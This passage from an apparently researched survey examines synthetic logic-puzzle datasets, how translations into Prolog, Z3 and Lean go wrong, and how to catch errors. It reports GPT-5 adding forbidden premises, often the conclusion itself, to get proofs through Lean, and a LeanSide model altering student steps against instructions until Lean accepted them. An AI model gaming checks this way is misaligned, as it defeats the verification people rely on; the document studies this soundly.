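A simpler remedy is to write more templates. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) nested templates inside one another to get dozens of wordings for each formula, with a vocabulary of about 100,000 words. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B on a version with a single wording per formula. It averaged 51.3 across their benchmarks, against 52.0 with the full variety, and the two versions tied on logic. A model pretrained on a large part of the web has probably already learned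 many ways to say "if", so varied phrasing may matter less now than in 2020.

The words that fill the gaps cause a different problem. *JustLogic* (2025) fills them with real sentences from a collection of about a million, and reports that models could sometimes skip the deduction and answer from what they knew about the world. FLD avoids this by using random words, but Sileo complains that this produces sentences like "the lard does hurtle pushup".

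Ordinary words can also add information that the program lacks. RuleTaker treats blue and green as unrelated, so one person can be both. Another dataset that Sileo examined treats "ugly" and "ugliest" as independent, though the ugliest person is also ugly. Sileo therefore asked GPT-4 for 150 descriptions that neither imply nor exclude one another, such as "owns a smart tv", and corrected the list by hand.

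Templates preserve meaning only when an ordinary reader understands them the same way the prover does, and even the word "if" can be misread. In classical logic, "if Ann wins, Bo resigns" is false only when Ann wins and Bo does not resign. So "it is not true that if Ann wins, Bo resigns" implies that Ann wins, which few readers would conclude. Sileo's grammar avoids this case because it never puts a conditional inside a negation.

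Stories make this harder to control, because a scene about musicians suggests rules that no clause contains, such as nobody being able to play two concerts at once. Wei and colleagues address this by telling the models they test that the story adds no constraints and that all choices are independent.

A compromise is to use templates first and then a language model. *LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds a formal world of facts and rules, converts it to English with more than 300 templates, and has a language model make the result more fluent. Starting from correct text should make the model's errors rarer than starting from a bare formula. The model can still drop a word such as "immediately" while rewording a sentence, which could make the stored answer wrong for the new text.

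### Puzzle-first and program-first side by side

| | Puzzle-first | Program-first with templates | Program-first with a model's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety | As wide as the puzzles collected, including structures nobody planned | Limited to the structures a programmer built in, with similar phrasing | The same limit on structure, but freer phrasing |
| Human labour | A prompt for the translating model, and possibly checks | Code and templates for each type of puzzle, then almost none | Less template writing, but checks on the wording |
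| Where errors enter | In translating each puzzle | In the generator or a template, and then in every puzzle that uses it | In the wording of single clauses or stories |
| Scale | Limited by the supply of puzzles and by model calls | Millions of problems on ordinary processors | Limited by model calls |

Translating a program into words is easier than translating a puzzle into a program. A puzzle leaves facts unstated, such as that Harry, who read *Walden*, is a person, and the model has to supply them. A program already contains everything that matters to the answer, so a model can put it into words clause by clause.

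On the other hand, an error in a program-first dataset does more damage to training. In most of these datasets the model reads the English, so an error in the wording can make the stored answer wrong. ProtoReasoning avoids this because its model trains on the program itself. Lacombe and colleagues warn that a small fraction of Reasoning Core's problems may contain errors, including mismatches between the English and the formal version, despite solver checks and several rounds of human review.

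A large dataset can also have little variety. The 83,657 puzzles in PuzzleClone come from 86 designs, and the 540,000 problems in LogicPro come from 2,360 exercises. A web collection of a few tens of thousands of puzzles could well contain more distinct kinds of reasoning than either, though no one seems to have measured this.

More designs would require more programming, unless models did the programming too. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) describes a pipeline in which AI agents create whole task families. Each family has a generator, which produces each problem as text and as a hidden formal version, and a validator, which marks answers against the solution to the hidden version. This removes most of the difference in labour between program-first and puzzle-first work. However, a language model now writes the templates, and a single reversed clue in a template affects every puzzle in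 the family.

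## How do translations go wrong, and which errors reach the training data?

Developers can throw away any program that stops with an error, so most mistakes that end up in a training set are in programs that run without one. Small changes to the race program illustrate both kinds of mistake.

### Three mistakes in the race puzzle

Each row below changes one line of the program. The query is still `second(Who)`, and the correct answer is still Cy.

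| Mistake | Faulty line | Orders that fit | Prolog's first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing bracket | `before(ann, bo, Order,` | None, because the rule does not load | An error message |
| "After" for "immediately after" | `before(ann, cy, Order)` | Ann, Bo, Cy and Ann, Cy, Bo | Bo |
| "Ann before Bo" reversed | `before(bo, ann, Order)` | Bo, Ann, Cy | Ann |

With the bracket missing, SWI-Prolog cannot read the rule for `finish`. It prints a syntax error and skips the rule, and the query then stops because `finish` is undefined. A syntax error is harder to notice when the unreadable line is one fact among many, such as a single `parent` fact in the family program. SWI-Prolog then skips that fact, loads the rest and answers from an incomplete list. It still prints the error message, but a pipeline that reads only the final output would miss it.

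Small models can fail to fix a syntax error. *Sequent-Prover* (2026) describes a model with 4 billion parameters that used Z3 on a question from the law school admission test. Z3's notation puts "or" before the statements it joins, but in seven of ten attempts the model put it between them, as in English. Z3 reported the error, and the model changed the layout or other parts of the program but never moved the "or", so it never reached an answer. Such failures waste computing time but don't add false answers to a dataset.

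The other two programs run normally. Asking for more answers would reveal the mistake in the program with "after", because a second order fits it, but not the mistake in the program with the reversed clue.

An unfaithful program can also give the right answer. If the model leaves out "Ann finished before Bo", two orders fit: Ann-Cy-Bo and Bo-Ann-Cy. Prolog finds Ann-Cy-Bo first and returns Cy, which is correct only by luck. If the list in the call to `permutation` had begun with Bo, Prolog would have found Bo-Ann-Cy first and returned Ann.

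### Kinds of mistranslation

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, list the ways in which a formalisation can depart from its text. Yu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct, Not Answer*, add a further one, the use of two names for one concept. These examples cover the main kinds:

| Kind of error | Sentence in the puzzle | What the faulty formula states |
|---|---|---|
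| Wrong connective | Either Ann or Bo rested, but not both. | Ann or Bo rested, or both did. |
| Wrong quantifier | Some runners rested. | All runners rested. |
| Wrong direction | If Ann rested, she won. | If Ann won, she had rested. |
| Wrong order of names | Ann finished before Bo. | Bo finished before Ann. |
| Mismatched names | Cy trained. All who train may start. | Cy is `trained`. All who are `training` may start. |
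| Invented premise | (no such sentence) | Cy was second. |
| Omitted premise | Cy finished immediately after Ann. | (nothing) |

Mismatched names cause errors because a prover treats `trained` and `training` as unrelated. *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026) describes a puzzle about an animal named Forest from ProverQA, the dataset that accompanies *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation*. One rule covers any snake that is stealthy or agile, but the puzzle never states that Forest is a snake. GPT-5 Nano's translation also used separate, unconnected properties for being carnivorous and for being a carnivorous snake. The prover could reach the correct conclusion only after Canoğlu and Qara added both missing links.

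An invented premise can be the very conclusion the model is supposed to prove. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 translate logic problems into Lean, a language for checking proofs, and then asked it to prove the result without changing the translation. GPT-5 sometimes added premises anyway, and in 59 of the 105 cases they examined, it had assumed the conclusion. It tended to do this after earlier attempts at a proof had failed. When GPT-5 wrote the translation and the proof in one pass, they found no systematic pattern of this kind.

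Contradictory formulas are especially harmful because a theorem prover can derive anything from them. In another of Canoğlu and Qara's examples, the clues imply that Michelle thinks outside the box and state that she cannot express herself. A rule adds that everyone who either thinks outside the box or brings joy to adults can express themselves. In ProverQA, "either ... or" means one but not both, so the clues are consistent if Michelle also brings joy to adults. GPT-5 Nano translated the rule with an "or" that allows both. The translated rule implied that Michelle can express herself, which contradicted the clue that she cannot, and from this contradiction the prover derived the false statement that she is creative.

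Canoğlu and Qara had five language models answer logic problems in English, then ran the theorem prover Prover9 on those the models had called uncertain. The prover changed 378 answers, 52 of them wrongly, and in 41 of those 52 the formulas contradicted one another. Prover9 always tried to prove a statement before its negation, so contradictory formulas always gave the answer "true". Another 28 changed answers also came from contradictory formulas, but for those problems "true" happened to be correct.

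Yu and colleagues counted errors in the translations of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, before they trained it for the task. The figures are shares of its translations, and one translation can contain several errors:

| Error | ProverQA | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solver cannot read the formulas | 12.5% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| "One but not both" becomes a plain "or" or disappears | 30.9% | 0% | 0% |
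| A general rule lacks its "for all" | 14.3% | 28.6% | 11.9% |
| A general rule has its parts grouped wrongly | 7.1% | 10.9% | 0.4% |
| One concept has two names | 2.8% | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| The formula has another wrong meaning | 2.8% | 1.0% | 10.7% |

The mix of errors depends heavily on the puzzles. ProofWriter and PrOntoQA (a synthetic set of true-or-false problems) never use an exclusive "or", so the most common error on ProverQA cannot occur there. On all three datasets, wrong translations that the solver can still run outnumber those it cannot read. With this model's translations, the solver gave the right answer for 53% of attempts on ProverQA, 57% on ProofWriter and 67% on PrOntoQA.

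### Programs that run and programs that are right

A theorem prover cannot check whether a translation keeps the meaning of the original problem, so *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (Thatikonda, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses final-answer accuracy as a substitute. Most researchers do the same, so the published rates are the share of programs that run and the share that run and give the right answer. *Draft-and-Prune* (Ni, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports both for AR-LSAT, a set of analytical questions from the law school admission test, and varies how often the model may repair a program after an error message.

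| Translator | Problems | Programs that ran | Right answers among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning (Thatikonda and colleagues) | ProofWriter | 95.0% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning (Thatikonda and colleagues) | FOLIO | 60.1% | 67.2% |
| GPT-4o, no repairs (Ni and colleagues) | AR-LSAT | 87.8% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o, up to two repairs (Ni and colleagues) | AR-LSAT | 97.4% | 46.9% |
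| GPT-4o, up to three repairs (Ni and colleagues) | AR-LSAT | 97.8% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5 (Kim and colleagues) | FOLIO | 98.2% | 85.3% |

ProofWriter's sentences come from a few templates, which probably explains why even a small model translates them well. People wrote the sentences in FOLIO and AR-LSAT. On AR-LSAT, almost every program ran after repairs, but more than half of the running programs still gave a wrong answer, several answers or none. The drop after a third round of repairs may be partly chance, since there are only 230 questions and the percentages seem to come from single runs.

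These rates are for older models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5, from 2025, did much better on FOLIO. When GPT-5 proved a definite answer rather than reporting that it was uncertain, the answer matched the dataset's label 94% of the time.

Getting the right answer is also an imperfect test of whether a translation is faithful, and not only because an unfaithful translation can reach the right answer by luck. Kim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 124 proofs whose answers had been marked wrong, and it judged 95 of the underlying translations faithful. Lean had checked the proofs, so either the judge missed errors or the dataset's answers were wrong, and both happened. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge did not notice. Kim and colleagues also found seven problems in FOLIO with contradictory premises and one with a wrong label.

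### Errors in hand-checked data

FOLIO's hand-written formulas have many more errors than its answers. Brunello and colleagues compared the formulas with the sentences and found errors in 42.5% of the entries they reviewed. In 10.5% of entries the formula broke the rules of the notation, for example with an unmatched bracket, and in 32% it was valid but had the wrong meaning. The first section left unclear which problems their 8.4% rate of wrong answers was based on. They probably used the 203 problems that Kim and colleagues count in that part of FOLIO, since 17 corrections are 8.4% of 203.

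Brunello and colleagues also reviewed 100 entries of MALLS, a collection of about 28,000 sentences that GPT-4 paired with formulas. They drew the sample from 1,000 pairs that its creators had described as human-checked. Of the 100 formulas, 42 were wrong, and 39 of those were syntactically valid but had the wrong meaning. Developers commonly use MALLS to train models to translate, so these errors can go directly into training. Some of the errors stem from ambiguous English. They judged 51 of the 100 sentences ambiguous, meaning that more than one formula was defensible.

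Errors in reference formulas also make good translators look worse. When Brunello and colleagues graded three language models against the corrected FOLIO formulas instead of the originals, the models' scores rose by 11 to 23 percentage points.

Canoğlu and Qara suspect an error in one of FOLIO's answers. The premises imply that the restaurant chain Subway does not receive many negative reviews and that *some* restaurants without take-out service do. The conclusion to judge is that Subway has no take-out service. FOLIO's answer is "false", which would follow if *all* restaurants without take-out received many negative reviews. With "some", the premises don't determine whether Subway has take-out, so the answer should be "unknown".

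AR-LSAT's answers come from a professional exam, but some are wrong in the dataset. Ni and colleagues corrected 8 of its 230 test answers and removed one question that did not match its text. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2026) corrected six answers, all of which are also on Ni and colleagues' list. Seven of the eight corrected questions have codes that point to a single exam, from December 2016. This suggests that someone copied the answers wrongly into the dataset, and that the exam's own answers were right.

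With real documents, people can disagree about the right answer. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) took clauses from confidentiality agreements and asked whether a second statement strictly follows from each. One clause allows the recipient to use information only for the purpose for which it was disclosed. The second statement is that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. This follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, and the clause does not specify whether it does. Two annotators agreed on 81% of such questions. Five language models translated the clauses for Z3, and the resulting answers were right between 42% and 75% of the time, compared with 48% for always choosing the most common answer.

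### An error in the wording

A correct formula can also have a misleading translation. FLD×2 is the 2024 successor to FLD, the corpus that Morishita and colleagues generate by building the proof first. It often uses "some" or "something" to state a universal rule, as in "Some man is unplanned if the one is a kind of a shadowed". The formula covers every man, but a reader could easily take the sentence to be about one particular man, in which case nothing follows about anyone else.

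Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, noticed that language models read these sentences as statements about particular things and then answered that the conclusion could not be determined. To test whether the wording was responsible, they took 161 problems whose proofs use such a rule and changed only the quantifier word, for instance from "something" to "everything". The formulas, and so the correct answers, stayed the same. They gave each model each version three times on the same day.

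| Model | Original wording | "Every" wording | Gain, with its uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 59% | 66% | 7 points (0 to 13) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 63% | 5 points (−1 to 11) |

Both intervals reach zero, so the evidence for each model is borderline, though both models improved. They still got more than a third of the reworded problems wrong, so the wording explains only part of their errors. But a model that reads "some" in its ordinary sense and answers "unknown" has reasoned correctly, and its answer is wrong according to FLD×2's label.

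### What the model trains on

Whether an error matters depends on what the model reads in training and what it has to produce.

| The model reads | The model produces | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|
| A program | The program's output | The answer is still right for the program |
| A puzzle that a model translated | The derived answer | An unfaithful program can make the stored answer false |
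| A puzzle that began as a program | The program's answer | Faulty wording can make the stored answer false |
| A puzzle | A program | A right answer can reward an unfaithful program |

**From program to answer.** ProtoReasoning trains its model this way, so a mistranslation does not make its stored answers false.

If the translator reverses the first clue in this puzzle, the stored answer to "Who was second?" becomes Ann. As in the earlier example without "immediately", correct attempts then score 0 in reinforcement learning, while attempts that repeat the translator's misreading score 1.

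**From a worded program to an answer.** The program is correct by construction, so the risk is that the sentences misstate it, as with the misplaced "not" in SATBench and the "some" in FLD×2. *QMFOL* (2026), in which a language model words randomly generated formulas, warns that such mismatches can make the stored answers wrong. Wording one sentence at a time appears fairly safe. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Thatikonda and colleagues changed single operators in formal versions of existing puzzles, for example from "less than" to "greater than", and had a model adjust the matching sentence. Three annotators checked 90 of the results and accepted 89 by majority vote. The rejected sentence came from a FOLIO formula that had misstated the original English. So if a program was itself translated from English, errors in that translation can carry over into the new puzzle.

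The usual test of a translation from puzzle to program is whether the program's output matches a known answer. The race program that leaves out "Ann finished before Bo" passes because it prints Cy, so the model receives full credit for a translation that omits a clue. A program that just states a guessed answer also passes if the guess is right. The test does catch many unfaithful programs, including the two in the first table that print Bo and Ann.

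### How many stored answers are right?

A simple formula estimates how many derived answers are right for the original puzzles. Let *f* be the share of faithful programs among those that ran, and let *c* be the chance that an unfaithful program gives the right answer anyway. If every faithful program gives the right answer, then

label accuracy = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *c*

The first term counts the faithful programs, and the second counts the unfaithful ones that still give the right answer. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of the programs are faithful (*f* = 0.8). For true-or-false questions, *c* might be about 0.5, which gives an accuracy of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. For questions that are hard to guess, *c* might be 0.05, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81.

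Hard-to-guess questions therefore produce more false labels from the same translations, 19% instead of 10%. But they help when the model writes the program and a known answer decides the reward, because an unfaithful program rarely gets the right answer by luck. The share of rewarded programs that are faithful rises from 89% (0.80/0.90) with *c* at 0.5 to 99% (0.80/0.81) with *c* at 0.05.

In practice, *c* can be higher than the chance of a correct blind guess, because a mistranslated clue often doesn't affect the answer. Juran and colleagues found that in the corrected FOLIO, an answer depends on 4.1 of the 6.6 premises on average. An error in one of the others does no harm unless it creates a contradiction. Consistent with this, Brunello and colleagues found that 42.5% of the original formulas were wrong, but Z3's answers from those formulas disagreed with FOLIO's labels only 18% of the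 time.

Canoğlu and Qara's results give a direct estimate of *c* for contradictory formulas. Of the 69 changed answers that rested on such formulas, 28 were right, so *c* was about 0.41. Most of the problems had three possible answers. A lucky right answer would be much less likely on a puzzle that asked for the full finishing order of ten runners.

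## How can a wrong translation be caught?

Two of the faulty race programs in the previous section run without an error message. One encodes "immediately after" as "after", and the other reverses "Ann finished before Bo". The table lists ways developers can find such programs, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Check | Main cost | Catches "after"? | Catches the reversed clue? |
|---|---|---|---|
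| The program runs | One run | No | No |
| It has exactly one solution | A complete search | Yes | No |
| A second model compares it with the puzzle | One or more model calls | Probably | Probably |
| Several translations agree | Several translations and solver runs | Unless they share the mistake | Unless they share the mistake |
| The program, turned back into words, matches the puzzle | Two or more model calls | Only in a comparison with the original wording | Only in a comparison with the original wording |
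| The program gives a known answer | Someone must already have the answer | Yes | Yes |
| A person compares program and puzzle | Minutes of skilled work | Yes, with care | Yes, with care |

### Running the program

A run usually takes a fraction of a second. It removes programs with syntax errors, and both race mistakes pass.

Jiang and colleagues, who built the LogicPro problems from programming exercises, also looked for failures inside programs that appeared to run. Some programs caught their own errors and continued, leaving an error message among the intermediate results. LogicPro began with 699,000 word problems. Two checks by a language model reduced them to about 595,000, and the execution check removed about 50,000 more, leaving 544,000.

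Requiring every program to run can also introduce mistakes, because a model repairing a program changes whatever stops it from running, even if that part was translated correctly. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices whose dimensions don't match. Lean rejected the step, and the model revised its translation until Lean accepted it, which corrected the student's mistake. The model had been instructed to keep the student's meaning even when that meaning was wrong.

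### Counting the solutions

Most puzzles are meant to have one solution, so a translation with none or several is suspect. To check for more solutions in Prolog, the developer asks for further answers until the search ends. In Z3, the developer adds a condition that excludes the answer already found and runs the solver again.

As the previous section showed, checking that only one finishing order fits the program catches the version with "after", which two orders fit. It misses the version with the reversed clue, which only one order fits. The check also catches the program that leaves out "Ann finished before Bo".

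A check can catch different wrong translations depending on whether it counts answers or whole solutions. If the question were "Who was first?", the answer would be Ann in both finishing orders that the program with "after" allows. A check that counts answers would accept the program, and the stored answer would be right. A check that counts finishing orders would reject it, which is better if the program itself will be used to train a model to translate.

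*Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematics. A model receives several candidate answers at once and tries to prove them. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers, the translation must be wrong. The model may miss a second valid answer, though, which can't happen when an interpreter searches all six finishing orders.

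Ni and colleagues built the Draft-and-Prune method around this check. A model first writes a plan in English that lists the people or objects in the puzzle and how each clue will become a condition. It then writes a Z3 program from the plan and can repair it up to twice. The solver tests every answer option, and the method discards the program unless exactly one option passes. The method runs this process up to twenty times per question and takes the most common answer among the remaining programs.

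Discarding programs raised GPT-4's accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4% on AR-LSAT, a benchmark of law school admission questions. Accuracy on three easier benchmarks was already above 98% and hardly changed.

Someone building a dataset would care more about the results for single programs. Almost all of GPT-4o's single programs ran, as the previous section noted, but only 47% of those gave the right answer. When the method kept only programs with exactly one answer, 45% of questions still had a program, and 89% of those programs were right. Some of the remaining 11% may be faithful programs that disagree with one of the dataset's faulty labels.

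The full Draft-and-Prune method uses about 125,000 tokens (word fragments that a model reads or writes) per question, three times as many as sampling twenty chains of thought. It helps stronger models less. Switching from chain-of-thought to Draft-and-Prune raised DeepSeek-R1 from 83.0% to 93.8%, while Kimi-K2.5 went from 95.7% to 95.4%.

The check catches few wrong translations on questions whose answer is "true", "false" or "unknown", because a prover usually returns one of the three even when the translation is wrong. For these questions, a developer can instead test whether the premises contradict each other. That test would have stopped most of the wrong changes that Canoğlu and Qara's prover made.

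### Asking a second model

Another language model can read the puzzle and the program and judge whether they match. The race program is so short that a current model would very likely notice both mistakes. The evidence is mixed on whether models catch mistakes in longer or subtler texts.

LogicPro used a model to compare each word problem with its code, and removed just over 5,000 of the 699,000 problems (about 0.7%) because the two disagreed. A separate check removed 98,000 problems that the model considered unsolvable, often because GPT-4 had supplied an unsuitable or overlong test input. The low rate of disagreement is plausible, since the problem and the code come from the same exercise and input, but a lenient judge would also produce a low rate. Only a hand check of the problems that passed could show whether the judge was too lenient.

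Brunello and colleagues had already corrected parts of the FOLIO and MALLS datasets by hand, so they could measure how well a model judges translations. They gave Google's Gemma 4 31B each sentence with its original formula and asked for a verdict of "yes", "no" or "?" (unsure or ambiguous). Its verdict was "yes" for around half of the entries in each dataset, and more than 97% of those were correct, compared with about 58% of all entries. On FOLIO it rejected only about 3% of the correct formulas. A developer could therefore keep only the approved entries, though Brunello and colleagues warn that this may discard the hardest examples. Gemma was also given a list explaining what each symbol meant, which a pipeline would have to produce first.

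A judge can miss a wrong translation. In one FOLIO problem that Kim and colleagues examined, a premise says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. The premise supports the conclusion only if those Olympics took place in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 translated both sentences into the same formula, so the conclusion followed immediately from the premise. Its reasoning included a remark that this reading would make the theorem trivial. The answer was correct, and the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, did not flag the translation.

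Comments in the code can also mislead a judge. A model may write `before(bo, ann, Order)` with the comment "Ann finished before Bo", and a judge that trusts the comment will approve the line. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a system that translates research mathematics into Lean and removes all comments before judging the translation. The system then runs four separate checks, using more than one model, and rejects the translation if there is a single confirmed error.

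### Comparing several translations

If several translators work separately, a mistake by one of them should show up as a disagreement. The easiest check is to compare their answers, as in the voting that Olausson and colleagues used. This check misses the error in the race program that omits "Ann finished before Bo", because Prolog's first answer is Cy for both that program and the faithful one.

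A stricter test is whether two translations mean the same thing. Two race programs are equivalent if they accept the same finishing orders. The faithful program accepts one order and the program with the missing clue accepts two, so they are not equivalent. For larger problems, a solver searches for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If none exists, the formulas are equivalent.

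*Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used this test to choose among ten translations of the same mathematical statement. One example asks for the product of 6 and the recurring decimal 0.666.... GPT-4 sometimes translated the decimal correctly as 2/3 and sometimes as 0.66 or 0.6666, which makes the stated answer of 4 false. The method used provers to group equivalent translations, then chose from the largest group.

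Translations are hard to compare mainly because two correct ones may name their variables differently, such as *a* and *b* in one and *x* and *y* in the other. With *n* variables there are *n*! ways to pair them up, so Li and colleagues tried only the most promising pairings. Ten translations can need up to 45 comparisons, but many can be skipped because if A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. On a sample of competition problems, the method raised the share of correct translations from 37.5%, when GPT-4 ranked its own candidates, to 42.0%. On a set of harder olympiad problems, the share rose from 32.9% to 41.1%.

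An equivalence check can accept a bad translation. In the example above, the provers also counted "4 = 4", which contains nothing of the original problem, as equivalent to the correct translation. A race program containing only the fact `finish([ann, cy, bo]).` would also pass, because it accepts the same single order as the faithful program.

Comparing translations also works poorly when the translators make the same mistake, as copies of one model often do. On AR-LSAT, a single GPT-4 program written from a plan gave the right answer 41.8% of the time. Voting among twenty such programs, without discarding any, raised this to only 45.1%. More varied attempts help up to a point. Ni and colleagues tested the full Draft-and-Prune method with GPT-4o and got 60% accuracy when the plans were written with the least randomness, 78% at the standard setting and 71% with more randomness.

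Kim and colleagues looked for disagreements by asking a model to prove a conclusion true and, in a separate attempt, to prove it false, with a fresh translation each time. If both attempts succeed, either the two translations differ or the premises contradict each other. Both succeeded for 7 to 11 of 203 FOLIO problems, depending on the model and the prompt. Most of these cases came from the errors in FOLIO described earlier, and without them no more than four remained.

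### Turning the program back into words

A model can also translate the program back into English. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, translated that English into a second formula. The translation passes if Z3 finds the two formulas equivalent. They tested this on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Each rule takes three model calls, and every Z3 query finished in under a second.

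On the first attempt, between 45% and 67% of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. For each rule that failed, a model then looked for the step that had gone wrong and redid the work from there. This raised the share that passed to between 79% and 95%, and took 6 to 26 model calls per repaired rule.

Amrollahi and colleagues tested whether passing the equivalence check was related to faithfulness by having a small language model compare each original rule with its English reconstruction. Rules that still failed the check were 1.45 to 2.52 times as likely as the others to have a reconstruction that contradicted the original or seemed unrelated to it. About 16% of the rules that passed had the same problem. The comparison is only a rough measure, because shared words tend to skew the small model's judgments.

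The equivalence check would miss both race mistakes. The program with the reversed clue translates back into English as "Bo finished before Ann", and an accurate translator turns that sentence into the same reversed program, so the two programs agree and the translation passes. The mistake with "after" passes in the same way. Failing the check seems to show mainly that a text is hard to translate consistently, and such texts may also be the ones that models misread.

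Comparing the reconstructed English with the original puzzle exposes both mistakes. Comparing vocabulary alone may not be enough, since "Ann finished before Bo" and "Bo finished before Ann" contain the same words. Li and colleagues scored the similarity with BERT, an older language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. On the competition problems, this method gave 39.5% correct translations, compared with 42.0% for equivalence and 45.3% for the two methods together. The similarity score can catch the "4 = 4" translation, because its English version no longer mentions the product.

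### Reproducing a known answer

When the answer to a puzzle is already known, a developer can run the program and compare its output with that answer. Both faulty race programs fail this test. The test requires a known answer, though, and developers often use an interpreter because nobody has one.

Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem by testing only the 86 seed puzzles behind their PuzzleClone dataset. For each seed, a script fills the puzzle's hand-written specification with the original values instead of random ones, computes the answer and compares it with the known answer. Each comparison therefore supports up to 1,000 new puzzles.

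This check can miss errors. The solver works from the formulas, so a sentence template that reversed a clue would not change the computed answer. Someone would have to compare the regenerated puzzle with the original to notice. Xiong and colleagues also made some puzzles harder by adding constraints, which the check cannot test because the original puzzles don't contain them.

An unfaithful program can also match the known answer by luck, as the previous section explained. With *f* again as the share of faithful programs and *c* as an unfaithful program's chance of a right answer, and if every faithful program passes the check,

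faithful share of the programs that pass = *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*) × *c*)

The previous section worked this out for a translator that is faithful 80% of the time. With a weaker translator, the difference between true-or-false questions (*c* = 0.5) and questions that are hard to guess (*c* = 0.05) is much larger:

| Faithful before the check | Faithful after it, *c* = 0.5 | Faithful after it, *c* = 0.05 |
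|---|---|---|
| 80% | 89% | 99% |
| 50% | 67% | 95% |
| 20% | 33% | 83% |

A matching answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence that the translation is correct. Asking several questions about the same puzzle would help. If an unfaithful program had an independent 50% chance of getting each answer right, it would get five true-or-false questions right about 3% of the time. In practice the answers are not independent, because a mistranslated clue that doesn't affect one answer may not affect the others either.

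### Review by a person

Human review is the strongest of these checks, but it is slow and reviewers make mistakes. For example, the supposedly human-checked part of MALLS contains many errors. Brunello and colleagues' two reviewers, both trained in logic, each reviewed half of the entries and then checked the other's half. Before discussing their differences, they disagreed about whether the original formula was correct for 9.1% of FOLIO entries and 7% of MALLS entries.

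At five minutes per program, checking the 43,021 programs in ProtoReasoning would take one person nearly 3,600 hours, or about two working years. Because manual checking is so slow, Brunello and colleagues used Gemma's labels to order the entries for human review. The reviewer reads any malformed output first, then the entries marked "?" and "no", and finally those marked "yes". Gemma also generates a new formula whenever it doesn't mark the original "yes", which removes many errors before the reviewer begins.

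| | Share to review for 90% correct, FOLIO | Share to review for 90% correct, MALLS |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas in random order | 76% | 76% |
| Formulas rewritten by Gemma, in random order | 61% | 29% |
| Original formulas corrected and sorted by Gemma's verdicts | 20% | 5% |

These figures come from a simulation in which the reviewer never makes a mistake, so real reviewers would need to read more. Gemma's corrections can also make a correct formula wrong. When Brunello and colleagues applied the method with three models to 213 formulas that were already correct, the models introduced errors into up to 5% of them.

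Reviewing a random sample takes less work than reviewing every puzzle, but it only estimates the error rate and doesn't remove the errors. Wei and colleagues did this with 100 of their puzzles. If their reported 97% means that three puzzles were faulty, the true error rate could plausibly be between about 1% and 8%.

### When every translator reads the puzzle the same way

Suppose Ann and Bo are both women and the second clue of the race puzzle is "Cy finished immediately after her". If "her" means Ann, the order is Ann, Cy, Bo, so Cy was second. If it means Bo, the order is Ann, Bo, Cy, so Bo was second. Each reading gives exactly one solution.

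If the puzzle's author meant Bo but every translator reads the clue as referring to Ann, the program still runs and has one solution. A second model approves it, and the other translations are equivalent to it. Translating the program back into words gives "Cy finished immediately after Ann", which looks like a harmless clarification, so a human reviewer who also reads the clue as referring to Ann will accept it. Only the author's own answer would reveal the error, and a puzzle collected from the web may not include one.

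Ambiguous sentences are common. Brunello and colleagues found ambiguity in half of their MALLS sample and in 17.8% of the FOLIO entries they reviewed. The practical remedy for ambiguous puzzles with no known answer is to leave them out, but someone has to notice the second meaning first. The study's two reviewers disagreed about whether a sentence was ambiguous in 10.2% of FOLIO entries and 13% of MALLS entries.

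## What does a model learn from formalisations nobody checked?

Some wrong translations will pass every check in the previous section, and many developers run only the easiest ones. Researchers have measured how such errors affect a trained model, though mostly in mathematics and programming.

### Wrong answers in supervised fine-tuning

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, tested an extreme case in which every training answer was wrong. They had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 maths problems. A checking program marked the answer right in 22,222 solutions and wrong in the other 25,778. The researchers then fine-tuned several models on only the right solutions or only the wrong ones.

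On five maths benchmarks, the models trained on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of the models trained on right ones. Their improvement over the original models was 94.7% as large, which is the more useful figure because it leaves out what the models could already do. Training on wrong solutions even helped the models solve the same problems those solutions had got wrong. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of its training problems before fine-tuning, 34.6% after training on wrong solutions and 36.4% after training on right ones.

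Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned how to work through a problem step by step. One arithmetic slip makes the final answer wrong but leaves most of the solution correct. Their results also suggest that wrong solutions help most when right ones are scarce. With only 512 right solutions, adding five wrong ones for each right one raised a small model's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%.

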